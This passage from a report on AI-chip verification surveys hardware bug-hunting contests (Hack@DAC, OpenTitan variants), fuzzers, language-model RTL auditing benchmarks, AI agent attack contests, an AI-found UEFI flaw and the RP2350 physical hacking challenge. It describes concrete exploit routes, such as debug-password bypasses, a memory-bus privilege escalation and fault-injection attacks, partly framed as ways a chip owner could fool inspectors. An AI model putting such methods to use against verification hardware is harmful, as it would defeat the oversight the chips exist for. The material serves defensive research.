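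Next, the organisers decide what the chip must protect and from whom. In 2018 they required that unprivileged software could not gain privileges, that the debugging port could resist an attacker with physical access, and that software could not disable the chip. The open designs lacked many protections that commercial chips have, so the organisers added some, including a password for the debugging port, access controls and a cryptographic unit.

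The organisers then insert the flaws. They work through the hardware section of MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses, a section Intel helped create in 2020, and look for a block of the chip where each weakness could occur. Many of the flaws imitate published vulnerabilities. They also repeat some flaws in different parts of the chip to test whether a team's tools catch every instance.

When a chip starts, its firmware writes the security settings to registers and locks them so that later software cannot change them. One planted flaw let ordinary software clear these locks through the reset controller and then rewrite the settings. The owner of an AI chip with this flaw could undo any protection the firmware had locked at start-up.

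After the contest, the organisers publish the altered design with a full list of the planted flaws, so other researchers can test their tools on it. *Security Properties for Open-Source Hardware Designs* (2024) cites the designs from 2018, 2019 and 2021.

### Two months of searching, then a 48-hour final

Teams first have about two months to study the design at home. In 2025 this round ran from 9 March to 30 April, according to DAC. Teams may use any tool or technique, and can run malicious software on the simulated chip to confirm a flaw.

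A bug report resembles one that a researcher would send to a chip company. The team points to the faulty code, explains what an attacker would gain and what access the attack needs, rates the bug's severity and proposes a fix. The judges check each point and consider how the team found the bug.

Scores depend on more than the number of bugs found. Kanuparthi and Khattri give more points for new tools at design conferences and more for working exploits at security conferences. In 2023, teams earned bonus points for clever automation, according to SIGDA's *2023 Hardware Security Challenge Contest @ Design and Automation Conference (HACK@DAC)*. A team could therefore win without finding the most flaws, and a winning score does not measure the share of flaws the team found.

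The best teams go on to the final, where they have 48 hours to search an updated design for bugs. The final lasted 8 hours in 2018 and 33 in 2019. The software company Synopsys gives the finalists access to commercial verification tools in its cloud. One of the 2025 winners worked for almost 48 hours without a break, according to George Mason University's *Hack yeah* (2025).

### What one team found in 2018

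A team from the University of Texas at Dallas described its search in *Hunting Security Bugs in SoC Designs* (Bidmeshki, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). The altered chips seemed to work normally. The organisers had also deliberately left the security specification incomplete, so the team had to guess some of the requirements.

The debugging port on PULPino was supposed to open only to someone who knew a 32-bit password. The team found several ways in:

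- The circuit compared only 8 of the 32 bits. An attacker needed at most 2⁸ = 256 guesses, when a full comparison would have required up to 2³², or about 4.3 billion.
- The comparison took place one clock cycle too early, before the circuit had stored the last bit. Even with the full 32 bits compared, that bit would not have counted properly.
- A reset left the "password correct" signal with the wrong value, so an attacker could reset the port and skip the password.
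- Another port gave the same access to the processor's registers without any password.

Another flaw was in the code that controlled the chip's general-purpose pins. If nobody had entered the password, the code correctly set the output to zero, but the next few lines copied the real data to the output anyway. Each part looks reasonable alone, and a reader can see the flaw only by reading them in order.

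Bidmeshki and colleagues found many but not all of the planted flaws. They ran out of time for formal verification and did not use lint tools, which scan code for common mistakes such as a signal that never receives a value. They later concluded that a lint tool could have caught a few of the planted flaws.

### How the teams scored

*HardFails*, by the organisers of the 2018 contest (Dessouky, Gens and colleagues, 2019), gives the fullest public count. It reports that 54 teams took part, 7 from industry and 47 from universities. It lists 31 bugs, 21 planted by the organisers and 10 already in the open-source design.

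The organisers also tested the same bugs with JasperGold, a commercial formal verification tool. Counting the entries in their list gives these results:

| | Planted bugs | Bugs already in the design | All bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 21 | 10 | 31 |
| Found by the teams | 10 | 9 | 19 (61%) |
| Found with the formal tool | 9 | 6 | 15 (48%) |
| Found by at least one route | 16 | 10 | 26 (84%) |
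| Missed by both | 5 | 0 | 5 (16%) |

The 61% detection rate that Dessouky and colleagues report is too high because it includes ten unplanted bugs that were listed only because participants discovered them. Any unplanted bugs that nobody noticed are left out. Teams found 10 of the 21 planted bugs, or 48%.

The study's text and table disagree about a few bugs. For example, the text credits one team with finding two bugs that the table marks as missed, and it describes one planted bug as part of the original design. Correcting these discrepancies would still leave the detection rate for planted bugs at about half.

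It is also unclear how much work the 48% represents, but it is probably what the finalists could find in eight hours. All 31 bugs on the list are in PULPissimo, which the organisers used for the eight-hour final. Dessouky and colleagues write that 54 teams searched for three months, and their earlier version, *When a Patch is Not Enough* (Dessouky, Gens and colleagues, 2018), gives 12 weeks, but the long first round used PULPino, for which nobody has published a similar count.

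The two versions also differ over two planted bugs involving PULP_SECURE, a setting that controls whether software needs special privileges to write to certain registers. The organisers replaced it in two places with PULP_SEC, a constant that is always true, which removed the check. The 2018 version states in one passage that no team found this flaw and in another that it was one of the two flaws teams found most often. The published version keeps only the second statement, and its table marks both bugs as found. According to the organisers, teams noticed the constant because it was such an obvious target for an attack on the chip's privileges.

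### What the formal tool found

The organisers used JasperGold in two ways. In property verification, an engineer writes a rule the circuit must always obey, and the tool searches for a case that breaks it. In path verification, the engineer names a secret and a place it must never reach, and the tool looks for a route between them.

The organisers had an easier task than the teams, because they knew where each bug was and could write a rule to catch it. Even so, they wrote suitable rules for only 17 of the 31 bugs, and the tool found 15. It detected 67% of the bugs that could disable the chip and 60% of those that gave an attacker extra privileges, but only 17% of those that leaked secrets. A verification chip depends on a secret signing key, so leaks would be among its most serious flaws.

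The size of the chip also limited formal tools. A formal tool has to consider every combination of values that the circuit can hold, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with the circuit's size. For one planted bug, the relevant part of the chip had 68 modules (separate units of the design's code) and about 9.4 × 10²¹ possible states. When the organisers loaded the whole chip, the tool ran out of memory and crashed, so they had to choose which modules to include. A wrong choice can hide a bug.

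The teams and the tool tended to miss different things. The tool caught 7 of the 12 bugs that the teams missed, and the teams caught 11 of the 16 that the tool missed. Five bugs escaped both:

- a fault that stopped the cryptographic unit from working
- the use of an insecure hash function
- an encryption key stored in unprotected memory
- a change that made it impossible to activate the security-enhanced core
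- a status signal for the general-purpose pins that was stuck at "on".

Dessouky and colleagues discuss the first three together because each involves many modules. This is why their text mentions three bugs that both methods missed, while their table shows five.

### How software could exploit a bug that every team missed

One bug the teams missed was in the memory bus, which carries requests between the processor and the memory. The bus's address decoder returns an error when a program requests an address it isn't allowed to use. The organisers altered the decoder so that if it raised an error while still handling an earlier request, it accepted the following request without checking it.

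Dessouky and colleagues describe how an attacker with no special privileges could exploit this with two programs:

1. Program A tells the operating system that it will deal with its own memory errors. Otherwise the operating system would normally shut it down at the first one.
2. Program A reads from an invalid address over and over, which fills the bus with errors.
3. Program B makes a single request to an address that belongs to the operating system.
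4. That request reaches the decoder just behind one of program A's errors, so the decoder lets it through.
5. The attacker repeats the trick to read or write any part of the memory. By changing the operating system's record of program B's privileges, the attacker gains full control of the machine.

The attack doesn't need a software flaw, so it would work even if someone had proved the operating system correct. An AI chip's owner could use it to change a training count held in memory.

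The faulty module had only 227 lines of code, and the teams didn't need to trace the bug through dozens of other modules. But the code goes wrong only when two requests overlap in a particular way, which a reader might easily not think of. JasperGold found the bug, though the organisers admitted in their 2018 version that this took significant effort even when they knew exactly where to look.

### Why teams missed the other bugs

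Dessouky and colleagues attribute much of the teams' difficulty to bugs that span several modules, because a person has to follow signals between files to understand them. The teams found 9 of the 16 such bugs (56%), which is not much worse than the 10 of 15 (67%) they found among bugs confined to one module. With so few bugs, the difference could be chance.

The teams also caught three of the four bugs that involved the most modules, missing only the unprotected encryption key. The three they caught were all mistakes in the address ranges assigned to parts of the chip. A formal tool has to model everything connected to those addresses, but a person can compare the ranges with each other or with the documentation. The number of modules is therefore a better guide to how hard a bug is for a tool to find than to how hard it is for a person.

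Firmware made other bugs hard to recognise. The organisers had added an encryption unit that fetched its key from ordinary memory. In a commercial chip, the key is stored in microscopic fuses. When the chip starts, the firmware copies the key to registers and then configures the hardware so that only the encryption unit can read them. Reviewers therefore cannot tell from the RTL alone whether the key is safe. The teams concentrated on the RTL and missed the unprotected key.

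Some bugs were hidden behind others. The organisers put five flaws into the unit that checked the debugging password, and the teams found three. One they missed was in the counter that tracked which password bit came next. After the last bit, the counter went back to the beginning, and the circuit did not clear earlier partial matches after a wrong bit, so an attacker could keep sending bits until the check passed. Dessouky and colleagues believe that the other flaws in the unit masked this one. A team that has already found an easy way past a password check also has less reason to keep studying it.

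The code for the insecure hash function did what its designer intended, but the designer had chosen SHA-1 and MD5, which cryptographers had already broken. A tool that compares a circuit with its specification will not detect a flaw in the specification itself.

Teams also missed bugs because of where they chose to look. Several started with the debugging port, an obvious target. Kanuparthi and Khattri recall that in the early years many teams kept to their own specialities, such as cryptography or processor cores. Teams whose members could cover different parts of the chip generally did better.

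Teams searched for bugs mostly by hand. In 2018, every team read the code, and most also used simulation. One team tried an open-source formal tool, but it could not handle the whole chip. Another team found four bugs by writing small programs that tried to read and write protected memory.

### Bugs that nobody planted

The 2018 teams reported flaws the organisers had not known about, and the organisers passed them on to the chip's designers. Some affected basic functions of the processor. For example, a mistake in the logic that interprets instructions could make the core hang. Others may have counted as flaws only because the organisers had changed the requirements. The original design placed no restrictions on debugging, so an unprotected debugging port became a flaw only when the contest required a password.

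The following year, some student teams again found bugs that the organisers had introduced by accident while preparing the design. Co-organiser Daniel Holcomb described his surprise at this in Semiconductor Engineering's *Hacking SoC IP Under Pressure* (2019). The organisers, who included security specialists from Intel, had not noticed the bugs.

### Later contests

The organisers have also run similar contests at other conferences. Paria and colleagues list HACK@SEC from 2020 to 2022, HACK@CHES in 2021 and 2025, and HACK@DATE in 2025. By 2024, more than 1,000 researchers had taken part in Hack@DAC over seven years, according to Black Hat's *The Hack@DAC Story* (2024). DAC advertised the contest again for its 2026 conference.

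A team from Auburn University came second in HACK@SEC 2021, which was held online (Turner, *Graduate students awarded second place at world's largest hardware security competition*, 2021). HACK@DATE began in December 2024 and ended with a 48-hour session at a conference the following spring (TU Darmstadt, *Mission Accomplished*, 2025). The winners came from the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences (TU Darmstadt's *HackTheSilicon @ DATE’25 Award Winners Announced!* (2025) lists the members).

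The Florida and George Mason team that won Hack@DAC in the summer of 2025 announced that it also took second place at HACK@CHES that year. A Hong Kong group announced the same placing in CALAS's *Excellence Has Been Recognized* (2025). The teams may have tied, as two teams did for third place at Hack@DAC in 2023.

| Contest | Teams | Length of final | Winner | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack@DAC 2018 | 54 | 8 hours | – | Dessouky and colleagues |
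| Hack@DAC 2019 | 44, with 14 in the final | 33 hours | Texas A&M University and Tortuga Logic | Semiconductor Engineering |
| HACK@SEC 2021 | 33 | – | – | Turner |
| Hack@DAC 2023 | – | 48 hours | Zhejiang University | SIGDA |
| HACK@DATE 2025 | – | 48 hours | University of Chinese Academy of Sciences | TU Darmstadt |
| Hack@DAC 2025 | 8 | 48 hours | University of Florida and George Mason University | George Mason University |
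| HACK@CHES 2025 | 9 | – | – | CALAS |

The figures of eight and nine teams probably cover only the finalists, while the 2018 and 2019 figures include every team that entered the first round. The table therefore does not show that interest has collapsed since 2018.

The 2019 winners had help from software that traces where secrets such as encryption keys travel inside a design. Tortuga Logic, a security company with an employee on the team, sold the software. No other team used it, and the winning margin was large. The team included students from Texas A&M, which co-organises the contest. Holcomb pointed out that they had also been among the top scorers the year before, without the company's help.

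The organisers described a later competition in *Trusting the trust anchor* (Chen, Kande and colleagues, 2022). They gave participants industry-standard tools in a ready-made environment, which removed some of the practical obstacles that had pushed the 2018 teams towards reading code by hand. Chen and colleagues conclude that existing tools have strengths and weaknesses, and that there is room for new ways to detect vulnerabilities. By 2025, most teams were using AI.

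Public accounts of the later contests mostly name winners and describe individual bugs, but don't give the share of planted bugs that teams found, so the 2018 figures are a poor guide to what a strong team could do today.

### Flaws in altered versions of OpenTitan

As a possible basis for flexHEG's guarantee processor, OpenTitan is the most relevant of the four designs to AI verification. Paria and colleagues, several of whom were on the winning team at Hack@DAC in 2025, describe flaws that they found in altered versions of it in 2024 and 2025. Many were in functions that a verification chip would also need:

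- Debugging: the block that tracks the chip's stage of life left debugging functions switched on in the production stage. Someone who bought the finished chip could still use them.
- Start-up: under one test condition, the power manager skipped a check that nobody had altered the chip's permanent start-up code.
- Secret keys: the encryption unit passed parts of its key to registers that software could read. A separate flaw left keys in place after a command to erase them.
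- Random numbers: a circuit that should have warned of faulty random numbers had its failure signals fixed at constant values. Predictable random numbers can make keys easier to guess.
- Side channels: a fixed setting disabled masking, a technique that mixes random values into a calculation so that the chip's power use reveals less about the key.

Contestants had no physical chip to measure power use on, but they could see in the source code that the protection was off. A contest on RTL can therefore catch some weaknesses that an attacker would later exploit with laboratory equipment, but it can't establish that a protection works in the finished chip.

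For example, the team used a simulated chip to confirm a flaw in a block that authenticates messages. Software can erase this block's secrets by writing to a particular register. The hardware should ignore the command if the write is malformed, but the altered version erased the secrets only when the write was malformed. The team sent a malformed write and then checked the registers to see that the secrets had been erased.

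Paria and colleagues sort their findings into seven classes. The largest are failures to erase sensitive data and leaks of such data. They do not report how many planted flaws they missed. Their findings are not evidence against the original OpenTitan, because the organisers had altered it. Some of the flaws, such as one in a communications port that produced false interrupts, would do little damage.

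### China's contest

Researchers from four Chinese universities organised a planted-bug competition, the Integrated Circuit Security Challenge, in 2024. Peng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Bug Hunting in the RISC-V SoC*. They chose OpenPiton, a design Hack@DAC had used, and planted flaws in its processor core and surrounding blocks according to five set strategies. They published the result as a benchmark called SecRisBen.

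Two leading teams found several serious vulnerabilities. One approach used formal verification to track how information flows through the chip. Another used the meaning of the design to generate the security rules to check. This addresses the difficulty Dessouky and colleagues had in writing such rules for their 31 bugs.

The challenge and the Chinese victories in 2023 and 2025 are evidence that researchers in both China and the United States can examine RTL for security flaws. Each country could therefore have its own experts inspect an open design for a verification chip, without having to trust the other's assessment.

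### How closely planted bugs resemble real ones

The organisers tried to plant realistic bugs, and for 18 of the 21 in 2018 they cite at least one published vulnerability. But a planted bug can differ a great deal from the flaw it imitates. One is based on a flaw in Nvidia's Tegra processors that hackers used to break into a popular games console. On the real chip, attackers connected by USB during start-up and sent more data than the recovery program could hold. In the planted version, the start-up memory is too small to contain the security code. Both flaws affect the same part of a chip, but someone who can spot one would not necessarily spot the other.

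Some planted flaws were probably easier to find than those in a finished product. Lint tools could have caught a few of the 2018 flaws. In the OpenTitan contests, Paria and colleagues found several flaws by running the project's own tests and looking for failures. The developers of a real chip would normally run those tests before manufacture, so only flaws that the tests missed would remain. Contestants also know that the design contains flaws, and they could compare the altered code with the public original, although the comparison would also show the features that the organisers added.

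The designs are simpler than commercial chips. Dessouky and colleagues chose them partly for that reason and consider their results a best case for the detection methods. But the teams had little time and an incomplete specification, whereas a company's engineers would have months to work on a design they already knew.

The 2018 list lacked some kinds of flaw. The organisers found one of these, which nobody had planted, while studying Ariane, another open-source processor. When a program tries to use a forbidden address, Ariane returns an error, but the number of clock cycles this takes depends on whether there is memory at that address. By timing the errors, a program can work out which addresses are in use, which helps an attacker to defeat protections that place data at random locations. Ariane's developers acknowledged the flaw.

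Engineers would have to follow the timing of signals through at least seven modules to rule out such a leak, and the standard formal tools of the time could not do this. Dessouky and colleagues regard timing leaks as one of the hardest problems in checking a chip. None of their 31 bugs was such a leak, so the 2018 score does not measure how many of these leaks the teams would have missed.

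## Fuzzers and language models as hunters of hardware bugs

According to Kanuparthi and Khattri, Hack@DAC teams relied on manual review and simulation for the competition's first few years, and began using formal tools and fuzzing in 2021. In 2024 and 2025, most teams used AI for every bug they submitted. They started with public chatbots such as ChatGPT, but by 2025 most of the research teams had custom-trained language models, which they were building into a workflow for checking any system-on-chip.

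### How a language model searches a chip design

Paria and colleagues used a language model on the altered OpenTitan designs. A whole system-on-chip is too much for a model to examine at once, so they worked through it in steps:

1. Split the chip into blocks, and pick out the parts that handle something sensitive, such as keys, privileges or debugging.
2. Choose the classes of weakness from MITRE's catalogue that could occur in each part. A cryptographic block, for example, might fail to protect secret data.
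3. Give the model the relevant code, a description of what the block must protect, and any failed tests or warnings. Ask whether the code contains each weakness.
4. For each suspected flaw, have the model write a property that a sound circuit would always satisfy.
5. Check the property with a simulator or a formal tool. If the tool finds a case that breaks a correctly written property, the flaw is real.

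One flaw the team found this way was in the block that authenticates messages. Software writes a secret key into this block's registers and should never be able to read it back. The altered design connected the key registers to the path that returns data to software, so a program could read the key and then forge messages. A suitable property to check would be that reading a key register always returns zero. The team also found this flaw through formal verification.

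The last step matters because language models often write properties that look valid but refer to the wrong signal or clock cycle. Paria and colleagues treat each of the model's findings as a suspicion until another tool confirms it, but they don't say how many turned out to be wrong.

The paper's baseline model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, more than two years before the paper appeared, so the results probably understate what a team could do with a current model.

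They also used a language model to write attacks. Given a bug report and a list of the project's files, the model picked the files it needed and wrote a test that triggered the flaw. This automates another part of the work of Hack@DAC teams, who have to demonstrate their bugs.

### How fuzzers test a processor

Fuzzers find bugs by running a design, and don't need to interpret its code. A coverage-guided fuzzer for processors repeats a simple loop:

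1. It generates many short programs.
2. It runs each program on a simulation of the processor and on a reference model, which is separate software that imitates a correct processor.
3. If the two end up with different values in their registers or memory, one of them is probably wrong, and an engineer investigates.
4. The fuzzer records coverage, meaning which parts of the circuit the program exercised.
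5. It keeps the programs that reached new parts, changes them slightly and runs them again.

Much recent work is about choosing better starting programs. *SimFuzz* (2026) begins with programs that exposed bugs in the past. *ReFuzz* (2025) reuses tests from earlier processors, because designers who reuse old blocks also carry over the flaws in them. It found three new security vulnerabilities and two other new bugs across several processors. One bug was in two successive versions of BOOM, an open-source RISC-V core.

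High coverage does not prove that a processor is secure. There are many ways to measure coverage, and *SimFuzz* warns that the choice often reflects human bias. *HiFuzz* (2026) uses several measures, including ones based on control registers and on the circuits that select between signals. Fuzzers are also slow because they spend most of their time simulating the processor and collecting coverage data.

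A processor can give the right answer and still leak a secret through its timing, so comparing final results would also miss this kind of side channel. *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts* (2025) looks for leaks by running two copies of a processor and tracking where their internal states diverge. On the BOOM processor, greater coverage was linked to finding more leaks. This is progress on the timing leaks that the standard formal tools of 2018 could not rule out.

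### Checking processors against their specifications

Fuzzers miss a bug if the reference model lacks the affected feature or if no test program triggers the bug. *VSpector* (Jia, You and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each from XiangShan, an open-source Chinese processor.

The first bug concerns performance counters, which count events inside the processor. When a counter passes its maximum and returns to zero, the processor should alert the software. XiangShan sends the alert for a single clock cycle, and the alert is lost if software writes to the receiving register during that cycle. A flag then blocks further alerts from that counter. Software that used the alerts to keep a running total would undercount, and a training counter built the same way would have the same weakness. Fuzzers can't detect the bug because the usual reference models leave these counters fixed at zero.

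The second bug leaves an outdated memory mapping in place after a command that should have removed it. To expose it, a program must switch on memory translation for virtual machines, use a page of memory, change the page's mapping, issue the command with one of two particular bits set, and use the page again. A fuzzer is unlikely to produce that sequence by chance.

Jia and colleagues' tool, VSpector, uses a language model to compare a processor's code with the official RISC-V specifications. The model extracts individual rules from the text, finds the code that should implement each rule, and checks whether it does. It then reviews each suspected violation twice, first for exceptions elsewhere in the specifications and then for mistakes in its analysis of the code.

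They ran VSpector on XiangShan and on CVA6, another open-source core:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Rules checked | 5,685 |
| Suspected violations | 1,083 |
| Left after the model's reviews | 217 |
| Correct when people inspected them | 148 (68%) |
| Distinct bugs | 73 |
| Previously unknown bugs | 42 |

The processors' developers had already fixed 19 of the new bugs and confirmed another 11. Jia and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheap model, which cost $909 to run. That is about $22 for each new bug, not counting the time people spent inspecting the 217 reports.

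For comparison, a leading fuzzer called DiveFuzz ran for 24 hours on each processor. It tried about 362,000 programs and found two of the 73 bugs that VSpector had found, neither of them new. Counting only bugs that VSpector found favours VSpector, and a longer DiveFuzz run might have found more. DiveFuzz also caught four known bugs that VSpector had missed, so a designer would benefit from using both.

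Not every departure from the specification is a security flaw. Some of the new bugs only produce a wrong result, but others affect permission checks or memory isolation.

AI agents have also examined part of an AI chip design. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) set up an automated workflow for NVDLA, Nvidia's open-source AI accelerator. They chose the module that receives configuration requests and passes them to the rest of the accelerator. The agents worked out what the module needed to protect, planned an attack and wrote the tests.

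The requests carry no information about the sender's privileges, and the module doesn't check them. It passed on 30 of 31 test requests, and the other was for an unused address. Whether this is a vulnerability depends on the rest of the chip, because a designer may have put the check elsewhere, so Hasan and colleagues limit their conclusion to the one module.

### How many planted flaws language models find

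The Hack@DAC organisers have tested language models on their own contests. In *AttackonCTF*, Rostami, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the altered OpenTitan designs from three contests in 2025, which contained 50 planted flaws. The models found between 75% and 83% of them, depending on the information they received. The human teams found 48% of the planted flaws in 2018, but in a different design.

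The organisers suspected that the models were mostly comparing the altered code with the public original. To test this, they used a language model to rewrite the code around the flaws. It renamed signals, rearranged logic and added harmless changes, and a formal tool checked that the code still behaved the same way. The table shows what happened when the model rewrote all of the selected code:

| What the models received | Flaws found: before | Flaws found: after | Correct reports: before | Correct reports: after |
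|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the differences from the original | 83% | 54% | 67% | 16% |
| The full code, with related code and weakness descriptions | 77% | 49% | 69% | 15% |

Rostami and colleagues conclude that the models relied on spotting differences rather than analysing the design's security. But the models still had access to the original, and the rewriting filled the comparison with harmless differences. The experiment therefore measures how much a misleading comparison confuses a model, not how well the model would do on a company's new chip, for which no earlier version exists. Even with the misleading comparison, the models found about half of the flaws.

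Both models date from 2025. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SecRTL-Bench*, tested nine models, including several released in 2026, on 413 planted flaws. Of these, 59 were in OpenTitan and 28 in Caliptra, the two designs that could form the basis of a guarantee processor. The models had to say whether a design was flawed, point to the faulty lines and repair them. These are the results for six of the models when they could consult the catalogue of weaknesses:

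| Model | Detection | Location | Repair | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 5% | 26% | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84% | 10% | 28% | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75% | 37% | 63% | 51 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 74% | 51% | 71% | 60 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 69% | 36% | 61% | 48 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68% | 23% | 43% | 34 |

The location score falls when a model misses faulty lines or flags correct ones. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest detection score but was among the worst at locating the flaws.

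The detection scores are hard to interpret. Peng and colleagues write that they measured detection on 270 unaltered designs as well as the flawed ones, but their percentages fit a total that includes only the flawed designs. Gemini's score without the catalogue, for example, was 78.69%, which is 325 of the 413 flawed designs. They report no separate false-alarm rate, so a model might have scored well by reporting a flaw in almost every design.

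In *LLM-Assisted Detection and Repair of Hardware Security Vulnerabilities in Verilog Designs*, Santana, Gyaase and Zheng (2026) found that their model raised false alarms about modules with no known weakness because it misclassified intended behaviour as a flaw.

Models do much better when they are told what to look for. In a separate test, Peng and colleagues told them that each design contained a flaw and what the design was supposed to protect. GPT-6 Astra then named 96% of the faulty lines on average, and about 70% of the lines it named were faulty. Contestants at Hack@DAC start with much the same information. When also given the type of flaw and its exact location, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra repaired more than 97% of the flaws.

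False alarms are less of a problem for an attacker than for a defender. If only 15% of a model's reports are correct, an attacker has to test about seven to find a real flaw, and can do much of that testing in a simulator. One good flaw may be enough for an attack, whereas a defender has to sort through all the reports and still worry about the flaws the model missed.

### Contests for AI agents

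In 2026 organisers began to hold contests for AI systems. In IEEE HOST's *AI-based Hardware Attacks (AHA!) Challenge* (2026), held at the hardware-security conference in May, some teams used language models to hide Trojans (malicious circuits) in small designs, and other teams used models to find them.

A more ambitious contest took place at the Design Automation Conference on 26 July. SETH Lab's *Autonomous LLM Silicon Red-Teaming & Hardware Exploitation Challenge* (2026) asked teams to build agents that attack chip designs with as little human help as possible. The lab, at Texas A&M University, is headed by one of the organisers of Hack@DAC. The agents had three tasks:

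- find security flaws in a design
- insert working Trojans
- defeat obfuscation in a netlist, the network of gates that software produces from the RTL. Designers obfuscate netlists to stop others from copying or understanding them.

Teams first submitted a two-page description of their system. Finalists then received the test environment and had to freeze their code on 15 July. At the final, each team had to show live its agent's reasoning, its use of tools and the success of its attacks.

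The judges considered how reliably an agent's attacks succeeded, how little help it needed, and how well it handled different designs and types of attack. They also gave credit for originality and for the quality of the display, so the most effective attacker would not necessarily win. SETH Lab did not publish the weight of each criterion, and no results appear to be public.

If agents become good at hiding Trojans, inspectors will need better ways to find back doors in verification chips. An agent that can make sense of an obfuscated netlist could also help inspectors examine a chip whose source code they can't see.

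### An 18-year-old flaw in server firmware

AI has also found serious flaws in firmware already in use. In 2026 Google and Anthropic separately used models to find the same flaw in EDK II, the open-source code behind the start-up firmware of most computers. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) dates the mistake to April 2008. Faisal's *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, maintainers had since revised the code four times, auditors had reviewed it and fuzzing projects had targeted it.

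The flaw affects machines that load their operating system over a network. During start-up, an attacker sends oversized error messages that overflow a buffer and let the attacker run code before the operating system loads. Google's researchers built a working attack that repaired the damaged memory to prevent a crash, then altered the firmware's signature checks. The machine then loaded an unsigned operating system even though Secure Boot was on.

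An outside attacker would have to reach the machine at the right moment and know its exact firmware version, but the machine's owner could easily do both. The flaw is in the server's firmware, not in an AI chip's own secure boot, but the owner could still use it to deceive an inspector who relied on the server to run approved software.

Google's system found the flaw in May. Before an engineer sees the model's findings, the system cross-checks them and tests whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. Anthropic's unreleased model found the flaw in early September from the source code alone and also wrote a fix. EDK II's maintainers announced the flaw on 22 October, but Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach machines in use.

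If two companies found the flaw within about four months of each other, a state with similar models could have found it too, and would have had no reason to report it.

### Why old test results lose value

In 2020, finding flaws in secure processors depended on how much time a few skilled people had. The top researcher in DARPA's bounty broke into Sanctum by reading its source code with one good question in mind. VSpector, by contrast, checked 5,685 rules for about 16 cents each. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to find software bugs and found that the simplest methods can be the most effective. The bugs it studied break a program's implicit rules but rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Many hardware flaws are similar, since a chip that leaks its key may otherwise work normally.

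A design that survived an attack in 2020 might therefore not survive the same attack today. Earlier searches can miss many bugs, even in a core like CVA6, which researchers have studied for years. The Hack@DAC organisers found a timing leak in it when it was called Ariane. More than half of VSpector's 42 new bugs were in CVA6, though some may be in features that its developers added recently.

In April 2026, Davis thought it was too early to tell whether language models were transforming the search for bugs or were one more technique that reaches places other techniques had missed. Either would make old results less reassuring, because earlier testers did not have language models.

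A language model would not shorten the estimated 2,000 years of guessing on Morpheus II, but it might find a flaw that makes guessing unnecessary. The failure of hundreds of people to find such a flaw in 2020 is therefore weaker evidence of security now than it was then.

Defenders can use the same tools, and have an advantage before manufacture, when they can still correct the circuits. The high repair rates in SecRTL-Bench suggest that flaws are often easy to fix once found. After manufacture, attackers have the advantage because they can apply each new model to a chip whose circuits are fixed. The designers of a verification chip would therefore want to repeat the search with the best available models just before sending the design to the factory. They would also need to keep searching while the chips are in use, to find new flaws early enough to change the firmware or stop relying on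 the affected feature.

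## Public challenges against finished chips and the role of physical attack

Some weaknesses exist only in the manufactured chip, so neither a person nor a language model can find them by reading source code. Whoever owns the chip can remove it from its machine, disturb its power supply, measure it and cut it open. Few companies invite the public to try such attacks. The best documented case is the RP2350, a small processor that the British computer maker Raspberry Pi released in 2024. The company offered a reward to anyone who could extract a secret from it.

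### What an attacker can do with the chip in hand

Fault injection works because chips are reliable only within certain limits of voltage and clock speed. Raspberry Pi's *Understanding RP2350's security features* explains that a brief change in voltage can make a processor skip instructions or corrupt data, and that false clock signals can make it skip security checks. A small coil or a laser can disturb one spot without affecting the rest of the chip.

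An attacker exploits a side channel only by taking measurements, such as of a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions. One measurement reveals very little, so attackers collect hundreds of thousands or millions and look for patterns. According to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 hacking challenge 2*, they often don't need to recover the whole key this way. Once they know enough of it, they can try every possibility for the rest.

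Probing means making electrical contact with the wires that carry signals, either on the circuit board or, with finer tools, inside the chip. For imaging, the attacker strips away layers of the chip and examines what remains under a microscope, often one that uses a beam of electrons or ions. Some imaging shows stored data as well as wiring. Stripping the layers destroys the chip, but that may not matter to an attacker who only wants the key inside.

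### The RP2350 challenge

The RP2350 costs about a dollar, but it has several features that a verification chip would need: secure boot, write-once memory for keys, and a setting that permanently disables debugging. It also has two defences against fault injection. Glitch detectors halt the chip when they sense a disturbance, and a coprocessor adds random delays to make faults harder to time.

Hardware security specialists Thomas Roth and Colin O'Flynn tested the chip before its release. Raspberry Pi's *Can you hack our new chip?* then announced a public challenge, which opened at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2024. The first person to extract the secret within 30 days would win $10,000. The security company Hextree, which helped run the challenge, built a circuit board that made it easy to disturb the chip's voltage and clock.

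*Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes how participants worked on their own chips. Each participant stored a 128-bit secret in the chip's permanent memory, switched on secure boot, locked the chip and loaded firmware that blocked access to the secret. They then had to extract the secret.

Nobody managed it in 30 days. In September the company doubled the reward to $20,000 and moved the deadline to the end of the year. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports that the company had received four valid attacks by the new deadline. Under the rules, only the best attack would win the prize, but the company paid the full amount for all four, $80,000 in total. Hextree, which the company had commissioned to test the chip, found a fifth attack outside the contest.

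### Five routes to the secret

All five attacks required physical access:

| Attacker | Method | What failed | In the revised chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Interrupted power supply | Reading of the security settings | Fixed |
| Marius Muench | Voltage fault | Restart command | Fixed |
| Kévin Courdesses | Laser fault | Signature check | Fixed |
| IOActive | Imaging with an ion beam | Memory that holds the secret | Not fixed |
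| Hextree | Electromagnetic faults | Lock on the memory | Fixed |

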